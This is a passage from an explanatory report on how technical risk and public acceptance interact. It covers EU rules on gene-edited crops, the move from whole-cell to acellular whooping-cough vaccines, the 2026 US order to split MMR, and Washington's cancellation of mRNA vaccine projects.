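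The company would send its evidence to the Dutch authority before a field trial. The authority has 30 working days to report, other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and a decision follows within 10 working days. If nobody objects, this takes about 11 weeks, and the result also covers later sale. Under the old rules, approval can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). The NGT-1 label would appear on the seed potatoes but not on chips made from the crop.

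Small changes to this design would move it out of category 1:

- If the company replaced the resistance gene's switch with one from a virus, the potato would be transgenic and outside the regulation.
- If it joined the resistance gene to a switch from a different potato gene, the potato would go into category 2, unless that combination already existed in the gene pool.
- If it also altered a single letter to make the plant tolerate a herbicide, the potato would again go into category 2, although this is the smallest edit of all.
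- Some wild potatoes make a leaf compound that poisons Colorado beetles. If the company copied that trait, the potato would go into category 2 too, even though breeders could try to get it by crossing.

The first two changes might matter to a toxicologist. Whether the last two mattered would depend more on how farmers used the plant and how it affected insects. A designer who knew only the potato's biology could not have predicted where legislators would draw these boundaries.

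### What surveys found about edited and cisgenic food

The 2010 Eurobarometer question about disease-resistant apples is still the strongest evidence that people care where a gene comes from. It found much more support for a gene from crab apples than for one from a bacterium or animal. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 people per country in most countries, but they described the crab-apple gene as one that exists naturally in wild apples, which may have made it more attractive. The questions were about inserting genes, so they can't show what people thought of gene editing.

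In 2013, for *Revisiting GMOs* (2015), Delwaide, Nalley and colleagues asked 3,002 people online in Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom how much they would pay for rice with different labels. People in all five countries said they would pay extra to avoid rice labelled GM, and in all but Spain they would pay significantly more to avoid it than to avoid rice labelled cisgenic. So the preference for genes from crossable plants also held for another food and when people considered prices, though the payments were hypothetical.

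The results for edited food are less encouraging. For *CRISPR versus GMOs* (2018), Shew, Nalley and colleagues asked people in five countries about a hypothetical food made with CRISPR. The share willing to eat both GM and CRISPR food was 56% in the United States, 51% in Australia, 47% in Canada, 46% in Belgium and 30% in France. On average, people valued the two about equally, and both well below conventional food. A company can't assume that shoppers will prefer an edited product just because it contains no foreign DNA.

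Most people may not have firm opinions yet. In the 2019 Eurobarometer on food safety, only about a fifth of Europeans had heard of genome editing. An Ipsos poll in 2021 found that 68% of Europeans who knew of the new techniques wanted food made with them to be labelled as genetically modified. The Greens in the European Parliament, who oppose the new regulation, commissioned that poll, but its result fits the earlier British outcry over unlabelled soya. These surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't show whether acceptance of editing rose before legislators loosened the rules.

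### Objections from organic farmers and campaigners

Organic farmers must keep category 1 plants out of their crops, although no laboratory test can reliably identify them. They can check seed labels and the public database, but once grain is harvested they depend on paperwork. The legislators partly addressed this problem by letting farmers keep their organic status when traces are accidental or technically unavoidable. That protects farmers, but it doesn't help shoppers who buy organic food to avoid these plants entirely.

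Critics also want a way to trace harm. Meunier argued that without risk assessments or detection methods, nobody could monitor a category 1 plant's effects on health or the environment after its release. Martin Häusling, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Briefing vor finalen Abstimmungen Neue Gentechnik bei Pflanzen* (Häusling, 2026) that uncertainties remained about the environment, biodiversity and health. Supporters can reply that nobody traces conventional varieties this way either, and that officials can still use emergency powers against any food or seed that turns out to be dangerous. This reply is strongest for plants with one or two small edits.

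Patents worry some farmers and breeders more than safety does. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* reported that the organic federation IFOAM and the seed-saving group Arche Noah feared corporate control of Europe's genetic resources. A company must declare any patents it knows of when it applies for category 1, but officials don't check the declaration, and a patent has no effect on the plant's category. The regulation provides for a voluntary code of conduct on licensing. It also provides for regular studies of the effects of patents, after which the Commission may propose laws. Meunier called these measures non-binding and said they did little for small farmers whose fields might pick up patented traits by accident. According to the recitals, courts should take such natural spread into account.

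Not all farmers object. Copa and Cogeca, which represent farm organisations and co-operatives across Europe, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Their members would have more varieties to choose from, while organic farmers would have to keep those varieties out.

Between three and seven years after officials decide on the first plant, the Commission must report on how the regulation is working. The rules on these decisions apply only from July 2028, so the first report can't be due before mid-2031. Legislators also wanted the Commission to monitor whether consumers accept the products, which may be difficult when the food carries no label.

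## Childhood vaccines: the new whooping-cough vaccine and the call to split MMR

The new European rules let plant breeders edit crops and keep most of the traits they want. Vaccine manufacturers gave up more when they redesigned the whooping-cough vaccine after many parents turned against it. The newer vaccine causes much less fever, but its protection wears off sooner. In August 2026 President Trump called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three separate vaccines. Redesigning the whooping-cough vaccine reduced a real side effect, but nobody has shown that splitting MMR would prevent any harm.

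### Whole bacteria or a few proteins

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection of the airways that can last for months and is most dangerous to babies. The older *whole-cell* vaccine contains killed *Bordetella pertussis* bacteria. The *acellular* vaccine contains one to five purified proteins from the bacterium, with an aluminium salt that strengthens the immune response. Doctors nearly always give either kind in the same injection as vaccines against diphtheria and tetanus.

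Whole-cell vaccines contain many bacterial substances that the immune system reacts to. These cause more fever, but they also seem to shape immune memory. *Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines* (Fal, Paradowska-Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people who had whole-cell doses as babies developed more of the T cells that help clear bacteria from the airways. Some adults still had these cells decades later. Acellular doses produced more antibody but less of this T-cell response, and later boosters didn't change the pattern. This could explain why protection from the two vaccines lasts for different lengths of time, but no blood test yet predicts who is immune.

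### Parents turn against the whole-cell vaccine

In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed seizures or other neurological illness after the combined vaccine, and newspapers and television covered the story. British uptake of the whooping-cough vaccine fell from about 80% to about 30% by 1978. In the epidemic that followed, doctors reported more than 100,000 cases, and around 30 children died.

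Uptake fell further in Japan. In 1974 about 80% of Japanese children had the vaccine, and the country recorded 393 cases and no deaths. Two babies died after vaccination that winter. The government suspended the vaccine, then resumed it only for older children, and by 1976 about 10% of infants were getting it. In 1979 Japan had about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

In the United States, vaccine supply fell more than uptake. In 1982 a Washington television station broadcast a documentary about children whose parents blamed the vaccine for brain damage. Families sued the manufacturers, and by the end of 1984 two of the three had stopped distributing it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors to postpone boosters to save doses. Uptake didn't collapse, partly because most states required the vaccine for school. Even so, reported cases rose from about 1,000 in 1976 to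 about 4,000 in 1986. That year Congress set up a compensation fund and told the health department to form a task force on safer childhood vaccines.

### Fever, seizures and the fear of brain damage

Parents were right that the whole-cell vaccine often made children ill for a day or two. In one review that Fal and colleagues cite, fever was about nine times as likely after a whole-cell dose as after an acellular one. A Swedish trial also found that prolonged crying and episodes of turning blue were more common after the whole-cell vaccine. Fever can set off a seizure in a young child. Barlow and colleagues (2001), who followed about 680,000 American children, estimated that the whole-cell vaccine caused 6 to 9 such seizures per 100,000 children. The children who had these seizures were no more likely to have later seizures or developmental problems than other children who had had a seizure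 with a fever.

People also feared that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage, and in the 1970s scientists couldn't rule it out. British researchers studied about 1,000 young children admitted to hospital with serious neurological illness between 1976 and 1979. They estimated that the vaccine might cause lasting damage once in about 310,000 doses. But the estimate was based on a handful of children, and a High Court judge who examined it in 1988 was not persuaded that the vaccine could cause such damage.

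The US Institute of Medicine also concluded that the evidence didn't establish that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage. Geneticists later found that several children whose severe epilepsy began after a whole-cell dose carried mutations in the *SCN1A* gene that cause an epilepsy called Dravet syndrome. The vaccine had probably triggered the first seizure of a disease they already had. Parents in 1974 couldn't have known this, so their refusal was partly a response to real uncertainty about the risk.

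### What the new vaccine gained and lost

Japan introduced acellular vaccines in 1981, and cases fell again as uptake recovered. American regulators licensed them for boosters in 1991 and for babies in 1996. Britain did not switch to them until 2004.

At first the new acellular vaccines seemed to protect children at least as well as the older whole-cell ones. In the 1990s, researchers could still compare the vaccines with a placebo in Italy and Sweden, where few children were getting any whooping-cough vaccine. In the Italian trial, two three-protein acellular vaccines each prevented 84% of typical cases, compared with 36% for the whole-cell vaccine. In the Swedish trial, a five-protein acellular vaccine prevented 85%, a two-protein one 59% and an American whole-cell vaccine 48%.

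Those whole-cell vaccines were poor examples of their type. A later Swedish trial of 82,892 infants included a British whole-cell vaccine that worked at least as well as the five-protein vaccine and better than a three-protein one. In Senegal, children given a two-protein acellular vaccine caught whooping cough about one and a half times as often as those given a whole-cell one. Whole-cell vaccines varied with the strain of bacteria and how the manufacturer killed them. The standard batch test measured how well the vaccine protected mice against a brain infection, which is a poor guide to protection against a human disease of the airways.

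The trials also followed children for only a few years, too short to show how long protection lasts. In 2012 Nicola Klein and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, compared 277 children aged 4 to 12 who had tested positive for pertussis with 3,318 who had tested negative. The odds of infection rose by an average of 42% each year after a child's fifth acellular dose.

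If the vaccine prevents 95% of cases at first, a vaccinated child starts with 5% of an unvaccinated child's risk. If that share rises 42% a year, after five years it is about 5.8 times as high, or 29%, and the vaccine is about 71% effective. In *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States*, the US advisory committee on vaccines reported a similar result from another study. Effectiveness was 98% in the year after the fifth dose and 71% after five years or more, though the plausible range for the second figure was 46% to 85%.

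Protection from whole-cell vaccines also fades. *Pertussis Prevention* describes a 1962 outbreak in Michigan in which the attack rate among vaccinated people was 21% in one group and 65% in another that had gone longer since its last dose. But *Evaluation of Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines* reviews studies suggesting that whole-cell protection fades more slowly, over about 10 to 12 years, compared with 3 to 5 for acellular vaccines. During a 2010–2011 outbreak, the odds of testing positive were 5.6 times as high for Kaiser teenagers who had started with four acellular doses as for those who had started with four whole-cell doses. This was not a randomised comparison, and the two groups tended to differ in age. The result also fits badly with the American whole-cell vaccine's poor performance in Sweden, which suggests that results depend heavily on the product.

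Health agencies have tried to make up for the lost protection with extra doses, which have added to the cost of the redesign. Protection from adolescent boosters fades quickly. In a 2012 epidemic in Washington State, their effectiveness was 73% in the first year after vaccination and 34% after two to four years. Chit, Zivaripiran and colleagues pointed out in *Acellular pertussis vaccines effectiveness over time* (2018) that such studies compare boosted teenagers with others who have had only the earlier doses, so they understate protection compared with no vaccine. Several of these researchers worked for Sanofi Pasteur, which makes the vaccines. Vaccination in pregnancy has worked better. In England it prevented about 91% of confirmed cases in babies under three months, who are too young to have finished their own doses.

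### Infection without symptoms

A vaccine can also prevent illness without preventing infection. Warfel, Zimmerman and Merkel (2014), at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave young baboons three doses of either acellular or whole-cell vaccine and then exposed them to live bacteria. Both vaccines protected against severe illness, but the animals given acellular vaccine carried the bacteria for about five weeks, as long as unvaccinated ones. They also infected unvaccinated animals housed with them. Animals given whole-cell vaccine cleared the bacteria in under three weeks, and those that had recovered from an earlier infection did not become carriers.

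The groups were small, and Fal and colleagues found no direct human evidence that either vaccine is clearly better at stopping transmission. But if people respond as the baboons did, older children with few symptoms could infect babies, and high uptake of the acellular vaccine would protect those babies less than its trial results suggest.

Whooping cough has returned in countries with high vaccination rates. The United States reported more than 48,000 cases in 2012, the most since the 1950s. In 2024, 29 European countries reported 209,674 cases and 84 deaths, 44 of them in children aged one or under. More sensitive tests and reduced exposure during the COVID-19 pandemic account for part of the rise. The bacterium has also changed. Of 753 American samples from 2011 to 2013, 85% no longer made pertactin, one of the few proteins in many acellular vaccines.

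Poland is the only EU country that still routinely starts babies on whole-cell vaccine. It had 89 whooping-cough cases per 100,000 people in 2024, while eight countries that use acellular vaccine had higher rates, including Czechia with 343. This is weak evidence for the whole-cell vaccine, partly because many Polish parents pay for an acellular one. A 2015 audit found that about 60% of young children had received privately bought combination vaccines.

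The World Health Organization advises countries that use whole-cell vaccine to keep it for babies' first doses, and to consider switching only if they can reliably provide extra boosters or vaccinate pregnant women. Most of the low- and middle-income countries where pertussis kills the most people still use whole-cell vaccine.

### Uptake against efficacy

A less protective vaccine that parents accept can prevent more disease than a better one they refuse. The share of children a vaccine protects directly is roughly its uptake multiplied by its efficacy. In the table below, 30% is the low point of British uptake and 93% is the European average for three infant doses in 2024. The efficacy figures come from the Swedish trials and the American estimates of waning. The table uses 85% for both the good whole-cell vaccine and the five-protein vaccine, because the whole-cell vaccine did at least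 as well in the second Swedish trial.

| Vaccine | Uptake | Efficacy | Children protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good whole-cell, after the British scare | 30% | 85% | 26% |
| Good whole-cell, with high uptake | 93% | 85% | 79% |
| Poor whole-cell, with high uptake | 93% | 48% | 45% |
| Five-protein acellular, soon after vaccination | 93% | 85% | 79% |
| Acellular, five years or more after the fifth dose | 93% | 71% | 66% |

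Even after its protection has waned, the acellular vaccine protects more than twice as many children as a good whole-cell vaccine would if 70% of parents refused it. At Japan's 10% uptake, the whole-cell vaccine would have protected fewer than one child in ten. The good whole-cell vaccine matches the waned acellular one once uptake reaches about 78%, if its own protection does not wane. This comparison leaves out transmission, which may favour the whole-cell vaccine.

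The comparison therefore depends on how long parents would have gone on refusing. In Britain, officials campaigned for the existing vaccine, and uptake passed 90% in the early 1990s, more than ten years before the country switched to the new one. Britain thus restored acceptance without a redesign, though the delay led to two large epidemics. The case for redesign was stronger in Japan, where uptake had fallen furthest. In the United States, uptake had never collapsed, so the main gains were fewer feverish children and fewer lawsuits.

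A milder vaccine doesn't guarantee that parents will accept it. In Poland, recorded cases of parents not complying with compulsory vaccination rose from 16,689 in 2015 to 87,344 in 2023, although families could buy the milder acellular vaccine throughout. Some of those cases were late doses rather than refusals.

### The order to split MMR

Trump signed the White House order *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) on 10 August. It recommends giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines as three separate injections "once such products are domestically available", and giving all childhood vaccines at separate visits as far as possible. It gave the health department's task force on safer vaccines, which Congress created in 1986, 90 days to plan for single vaccines while keeping the combined ones available. The order also recommends vaccinating every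 child against 11 diseases, down from 18 in 2024.

The order cites only one piece of evidence, a health department assessment that compared American recommendations with those of other rich countries. AMCP (2026), an association of managed-care pharmacists, noted that the assessment did not appear to be peer-reviewed and was written by two prominent sceptics of the COVID-19 vaccine. The assessment compares how many vaccines and doses children receive, which doesn't show whether doctors should combine them. Splitting MMR would take the United States further from those countries. Anna Durbin of Johns Hopkins University told Perrone (2026), in *Trump wants big pharma to split kids’ vaccines. They’ll probably ignore him*, that American children would get many more separate injections than children in comparable countries.

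AP's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026) reported that Trump suggested at the signing that the number or timing of vaccines might explain rising rates of autism. Decades of studies have found no link. MMR occasionally causes fever seizures, but spacing vaccines out could make these more likely. Hambidge and colleagues (2014) found that the rise in seizures after MMR was about twice as large in children vaccinated late, at 16 to 23 months, as in those vaccinated at 12 to 15 months.

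Children now have two MMR injections, one at about a year old and one from the age of four. Separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines would mean six injections at six visits. All three contain live, weakened viruses, and doctors leave at least four weeks between live vaccines not given on the same day. A one-year-old would therefore get the last vaccine at least eight weeks after the first, or at least twelve if the chickenpox vaccine, which is also live, had its own visit. Unless the measles vaccine came first, the child would be unprotected against measles for longer.

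Families would also have more appointments to miss. If 98% of children attended each visit, about 96% would complete two visits but only 89% would complete six. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, because families who miss one appointment are likely to miss others. But according to The Straits Times' *Trust in measles vaccines falls in US, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026), 92.5% of American kindergarten children were up to date in 2025, already below the 95% that experts think necessary to stop outbreaks.

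No company sells single measles, mumps or rubella vaccines in the United States, and the government can't force one to. Perrone reported that a new vaccine plant typically takes about five years to design, build and get approved, and that the FDA would have to license each vaccine separately. Georgetown CCF's *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026) put the wait for single vaccines at up to a decade. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher, saw no reason for manufacturers to compete with their own combined product. States, not the president, decide which vaccines schools require. The task force's 8 November deadline passed without a published plan, according to *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines* in The Defender, which is published by a group that campaigns against vaccines.

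The order could still affect children before any single vaccine exists if parents delay MMR to wait for one. Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline* reported that the CDC had counted 5,182 measles cases that year by 6 November. Eleven days later, the country lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000.

Britain faced a similar demand after 1998, when the doctor Andrew Wakefield linked MMR to autism in a paper that *The Lancet* later retracted. He recommended single vaccines. The government refused to offer them, arguing that they would leave children unprotected for longer. English uptake fell from about 92% to 80% by 2004, then recovered to over 90% by 2012 with the combined vaccine unchanged. Some parents might have accepted single vaccines in the meantime, so the recovery doesn't show that the government's refusal did no harm.

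### What parents believe about spacing

In October 2026, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 48% of American parents thought spacing out vaccines was healthier for children, while 52% chose the statement that no strong evidence supports this, according to Erzen in *29% of MAHA Parents Say MMR Vaccine Risks Outweigh Benefits*. Among Republican-leaning parents, 69% thought spacing was healthier, while 68% of Democratic-leaning parents saw no strong evidence for it. Parents had to choose between two answers, which can make opinions look firmer than they are.

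People also favor spacing out vaccines for reasons other than the one in the order. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports a spring 2026 poll in which 42% of adults supported reducing the childhood schedule. Of these, 63% said a major reason was that children were getting too many vaccines too early, and only 25% said a major reason was consistency with countries such as Denmark.

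Parents who skip or delay vaccines are more likely to believe false claims about them. In May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines thought it probably or definitely true that MMR had been proven to cause autism, compared with 30% of those who kept up to date. The belief may have led to the delay, or parents may have adopted it afterwards to justify their choice. A separate measles vaccine would not reassure a parent who blames the measles component.

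Trust in MMR has fallen without any new evidence that it is dangerous. The share of Americans who called it safe for children dropped from 84% in May 2020 to 76% in September 2026, according to Reuters/Ipsos polls reported by The Straits Times. By the test in the first section, acceptance was at least partly independent of technical risk. Other measures of support for vaccines have improved as measles has returned. WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* reported that 47% of adults held that view in October 2026, up from 40% two years before.

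A White House spokesman told Perrone that giving parents more options would "ultimately" raise vaccination rates. Some parents who now refuse MMR might accept single vaccines, but at most 7.5% of kindergarten children could be gained this way, and many of them may lack vaccines for other reasons. Far more parents now use the combined vaccine while believing that spacing is healthier. If single vaccines reached a third of the unvaccinated children, coverage would rise by 2.5 percentage points. But if 48% of the families who now vaccinate switched to single vaccines, that gain would disappear once about 6% of them failed to finish. With 98% attendance at each of four extra visits, about 8% would fail to finish. Fewer families might switch. The makers of the acellular whooping-cough vaccine didn't face this problem, because their redesign didn't add any visits to a baby's first course.

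## mRNA vaccines from emergency success to contested platform

Japan took about six years to replace its whole-cell whooping-cough vaccine. By contrast, Moderna designed a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, and Americans could get it by December. It used messenger RNA (mRNA), which lets a manufacturer change a vaccine's target while keeping most of the production process. Since 2025 the US government has cancelled much of its own work on mRNA vaccines. One senior official said the vaccines protect poorly, and another said the public doesn't trust them.

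### How the vaccine works and why it is a platform

Cells store their genes as DNA in the nucleus and copy them into mRNA, which carries the instructions to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. An mRNA vaccine supplies mRNA from outside, and the body's cells briefly use it to make a viral protein.

For COVID-19, designers chose the spike protein on the virus's surface as the target. They changed two of its building blocks to hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, because antibodies against that shape block infection best. They also replaced one of the four RNA "letters" with a slightly altered version, because ordinary mRNA from outside triggers a defence that makes cells stop reading it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023 for discovering how to avoid this. Tiny fat particles carry the mRNA into cells, where ribosomes use it to make the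 spike, and the immune system learns to recognise the protein. Enzymes in the cells break down the mRNA, mostly within days.

The mRNA does not enter the nucleus, and the vaccine contains no enzyme that could copy it into DNA. KFF reports that people have received more than 6 billion doses of mRNA vaccines since 2020 and that there is no evidence they alter human DNA.

Manufacturers make the vaccine by using enzymes to copy a DNA template into mRNA in a tank, then purifying the mRNA and mixing it with the fats. A vaccine for a different disease needs a new template, but the tanks, the fats and most of the quality checks can stay the same. Companies call mRNA a *platform* because so much of the process can be reused, whereas most older vaccines need a separate process for each germ.

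A shared process doesn't guarantee a good vaccine, though. Moderna's mRNA vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm unborn babies, failed its main trial in 2025. Each new vaccine still needs the right target and its own trials.

### What scientists knew, and when

The first results, in late 2020, were better than most experts had hoped. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their trial. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, the figures were 185 and 11, or 94%. But researchers had followed the volunteers for a median of only about two months, so nobody knew how long protection would last.

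The trials also showed that many people would have a sore arm, tiredness or fever for a day or two. Within weeks of the rollout, American officials had measured severe allergic reactions at about 5 per million doses.

In the spring of 2021, Israeli doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in vaccinated young men. The FDA added a warning on 25 June, after Americans had received more than 300 million doses. In reports collected up to that August, the rate after a second Pfizer dose was about 106 per million in boys of 16 and 17, and 71 per million in boys of 12 to 15. It was much lower in women and older men. Most patients went to hospital, and most of those had recovered from their symptoms by discharge.

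The trials were too small to find this. In Pfizer's trial, about 1,100 children aged 12 to 15 received the vaccine, roughly half of them boys. At 71 cases per million, the expected number of cases among those boys was about 0.04.

Moderna's vaccine, which contained about three times as much mRNA as Pfizer's, carried a higher risk of myocarditis. Nordic researchers estimated that a second Moderna dose caused about 18 extra cases per 100,000 men aged 16 to 24, compared with about 6 for a second Pfizer dose. In October 2021 the Nordic countries began steering young men or adolescents away from Moderna's vaccine, a change based directly on technical evidence. COVID-19 also causes myocarditis, and in most groups it does so more often than vaccination, though English researchers found an exception in men under 40 after a second Moderna dose. The risk from vaccination has since fallen, and in 2025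 the FDA put it at about 27 cases per million doses of the 2023–24 vaccines in males aged 12 to 24.

Protection also did not last as long as the first results suggested. The virus changed, antibodies faded, and by the end of 2021 vaccinated people were often catching COVID-19, though they were still much less likely to become severely ill. A CDC-led study estimated that the 2025–26 vaccine cut emergency visits and hospital stays for COVID-19 by at least 50%. According to KFF, Jay Bhattacharya, the CDC's acting director, cancelled its publication in the agency's journal because he objected to the method, and another journal published it months later. The method, which the CDC also uses for flu vaccines, compares the vaccination records of patients who test positive with those of patients who test negative.

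Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ widely. Brenner (2025), in *Shot Sighted*, cited at least 14.4 million worldwide, based on a model that covered only the first year of vaccination and included other types of vaccine. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million for the whole period up to 2024. Even the lower figure far exceeds the known harm from myocarditis, but the benefit went overwhelmingly to older people, while the myocarditis risk fell mainly on young men.

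### American acceptance from 2020 to 2026

By May 2023, about 81% of Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, nearly always an mRNA one. About 17% had received the updated booster offered from the previous autumn, and about 23% of adults later got the 2024–25 vaccine. Early uptake overstates how willing people were, because many employers, universities and cities required vaccination in 2021. Low booster uptake doesn't necessarily show that people had come to fear the vaccine, because by then most had already been infected, the virus killed a smaller share of those who caught it, and a healthy young adult had less to gain from another dose.

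These reasons can't explain the difference between the parties. In early 2021, 29% of Republicans said they would "definitely not" get vaccinated, according to KFF's *Halting mRNA Research Could Deepen the Public's Distrust and Uncertainty* (2025). Many of them mentioned the new technology and possible long-term effects. Doctors had not yet linked the vaccine to myocarditis, so that discovery can't have caused their refusal. By September 2021, about nine in ten Democrats but fewer than six in ten Republicans said they had received a dose. The vaccine's risk is the same for both parties, and Republicans are older on average, which should have made them more willing to get vaccinated.

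Surveys since then have asked about the technology, the scientists and the agencies. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about scientists, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation asked about agencies:

| Survey | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, spring 2025 | Is mRNA technology "generally safe" or "generally unsafe", or do you not know enough to say? | 32% safe, 16% unsafe, 52% don't know enough |
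| KFF, July 2025 | Will you get the COVID-19 vaccine if it is available this autumn? | About 70% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 2026 | How far do you trust vaccine scientists to put the interests of "people like you" first? | 69% a moderate amount or more |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation, March–April 2026 | Do you trust the CDC's recommendations to improve health? | 50% do, down from 77% a year earlier |
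| KFF, May 2026 | Is it true that mRNA vaccines can change your DNA? | 31% "definitely false", up from 24% in April 2025 |

Many more people are unsure about mRNA technology than hostile to it. Of those with an opinion, twice as many thought it safe as unsafe. Among Republicans, 23% thought it unsafe and 15% thought it safe, but 61% said they didn't know enough to say. At least half of all adults thought the claim about DNA was only "probably" true or "probably" false.

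Trust in vaccine scientists (69%) was about the same as trust in medical scientists (72%) and in scientists generally (70%), which suggests that the public has not turned against the people who make vaccines. However, the 69% includes 31% who trusted them only "a moderate amount", and the question didn't mention mRNA, so someone could trust the scientists and still refuse the vaccine. Trust in the CDC fell because Democrats' trust dropped from 92% to 34% after the Trump administration replaced its leaders. Republicans' trust rose slightly, from 63% to 67%.

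Britain's experience with the same vaccines differed from that of the United States. In December 2020 it became the first country to use Pfizer's vaccine outside a trial. In early 2021 more than 90% of adults said they had accepted a vaccine or would, and about 93% of people aged 12 and over eventually had a first dose. When rare blood clots turned up after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a modified virus, official advisers recommended that people under 40 have a different one, usually mRNA. To many young Britons, mRNA was therefore the safer choice. In the 2024–25 season about 60% of people over 65 in England had a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about 45% in the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the English health service's practice of inviting people individually.

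Britain has since limited free doses to a smaller group, mainly people aged 75 and over, because its advisers judged that vaccinating others was no longer worth the cost. Britain still supports the technology, and Moderna opened an mRNA vaccine factory in Oxfordshire in 2025 under a ten-year agreement with the government.

### Why Washington cancelled its mRNA projects

In May 2025 the US health department revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird-flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the end of 22 more mRNA projects, worth about $500 million, at the agency that prepares for pandemics and biological attacks.

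The cancellations listed in Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) include terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, mRNA work removed from other contracts, and rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur that the Department of Health and Human Services had not yet funded. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reported that other mRNA projects funded by the department could continue, and described months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

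Kennedy's stated reason was technical: he said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He had a point about infection, since vaccinated people often catch COVID-19. But the vaccines still prevented many severe cases, and conventional flu vaccines also protect only partly. His argument was a better reason to look for better vaccines than to stop work on mRNA.

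A few days later Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave another reason: the platform was "no longer viable" because the public distrusted it, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH director says public distrust prompted federal mRNA vaccine development discontinuation*. In a newspaper article quoted by The Hill, he wrote that mRNA had "failed a crucial test: earning public trust", and he blamed vaccine mandates under the Biden administration. He still thought the technology was promising for diseases such as cancer.

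Bhattacharya was right that a pandemic vaccine has limited use if much of the country refuses it. Six in ten Republicans told KFF in July 2025 they would definitely not get that autumn's COVID-19 vaccine. But his account of public opinion doesn't fit the surveys, in which 16% of adults called the technology unsafe and about half had no view. Ferric Fang, a clinician and scientist, called the undecided half an "educational opportunity, not a justification to terminate research" in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *NIH Is Sowing “mRNA Distrust”*.

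In *The Bad-Faith "Rationale" for Halting NIH Support for mRNA Vaccine Research*, Weitz objected that Bhattacharya ignored how health department leaders and anti-vaccine influencers had weakened public trust. Kennedy had questioned the safety of the COVID-19 vaccines from the start. Officials can therefore help cause the distrust they later cite as a reason to act. Surveys can't separate their influence from that of mandates, side effects or social media, and many Republicans refused the vaccine four years before Kennedy took office.

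KFF warned at the time that the cancellation might deepen public doubt. But between April 2025 and May 2026, the share of people who firmly rejected the DNA claim rose, and the share who had heard it fell from 45% to 36%. People may still have become warier of the vaccines for other reasons, but the cancellation did not make this belief more common.

Officials acting in the public's name made the decision, and they disagreed about the reasons for it. Public opinion, particularly among Republicans, made the decision politically easier, but no poll had found a majority who wanted the work to stop. By the test in the first section, acceptance was at least partly independent of technical risk, because the party gap opened before doctors had found the vaccine's main serious side effect and persisted as estimates of that risk fell.

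In 2025 state legislators in Idaho, Iowa, Minnesota and Montana tried to go further, introducing bills to ban or suspend mRNA vaccines. Iowa's bill would have made giving one a misdemeanour, and Minnesota's would have classed them as weapons of mass destruction. Montana's Republican-controlled House voted its bill down, even though Republican voters were more sceptical of mRNA than anyone else. None of the four bills became law that year.

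### The turn to whole-virus vaccines

The government had already chosen a replacement, Generation Gold Standard, which it announced on 1 May 2025. NIH (2025) described it as a platform for vaccines against many strains of flu and coronavirus. Philpott (2025) put its budget at $500 million, about as much as the mRNA projects cancelled in August were worth.

Workers grow the virus, kill it with the chemical beta-propiolactone and use the whole particle. This exposes the immune system to many viral proteins, including some that change less between strains than the surface proteins most vaccines target. The leading candidate, BPL-1357, combines four killed bird-flu viruses and is given through the nose. Its designers hope this route will build immunity where the virus enters, reducing spread as well as illness.

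A vaccine like this would need fewer updates, and governments could stockpile it before a pandemic. Doses would then be available on the first day, sooner than even the fastest mRNA vaccine. BPL-1357 protected mice and ferrets against several flu strains. This is encouraging, but people have usually had flu many times before, so the vaccine may not work as broadly in them. MedPath's *HHS and NIH Launch "Generation Gold Standard" Universal Vaccine Platform* gave 2029 as the target for FDA approval.

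There was a scientific case for investing in this platform, but a government unsure which would work could have paid for both instead of cancelling the other. It is also unclear whether the public prefers older technology. The whole-cell whooping-cough vaccine, for example, lost parents' confidence partly because whole germs provoke more fever.

### The first mRNA flu vaccine

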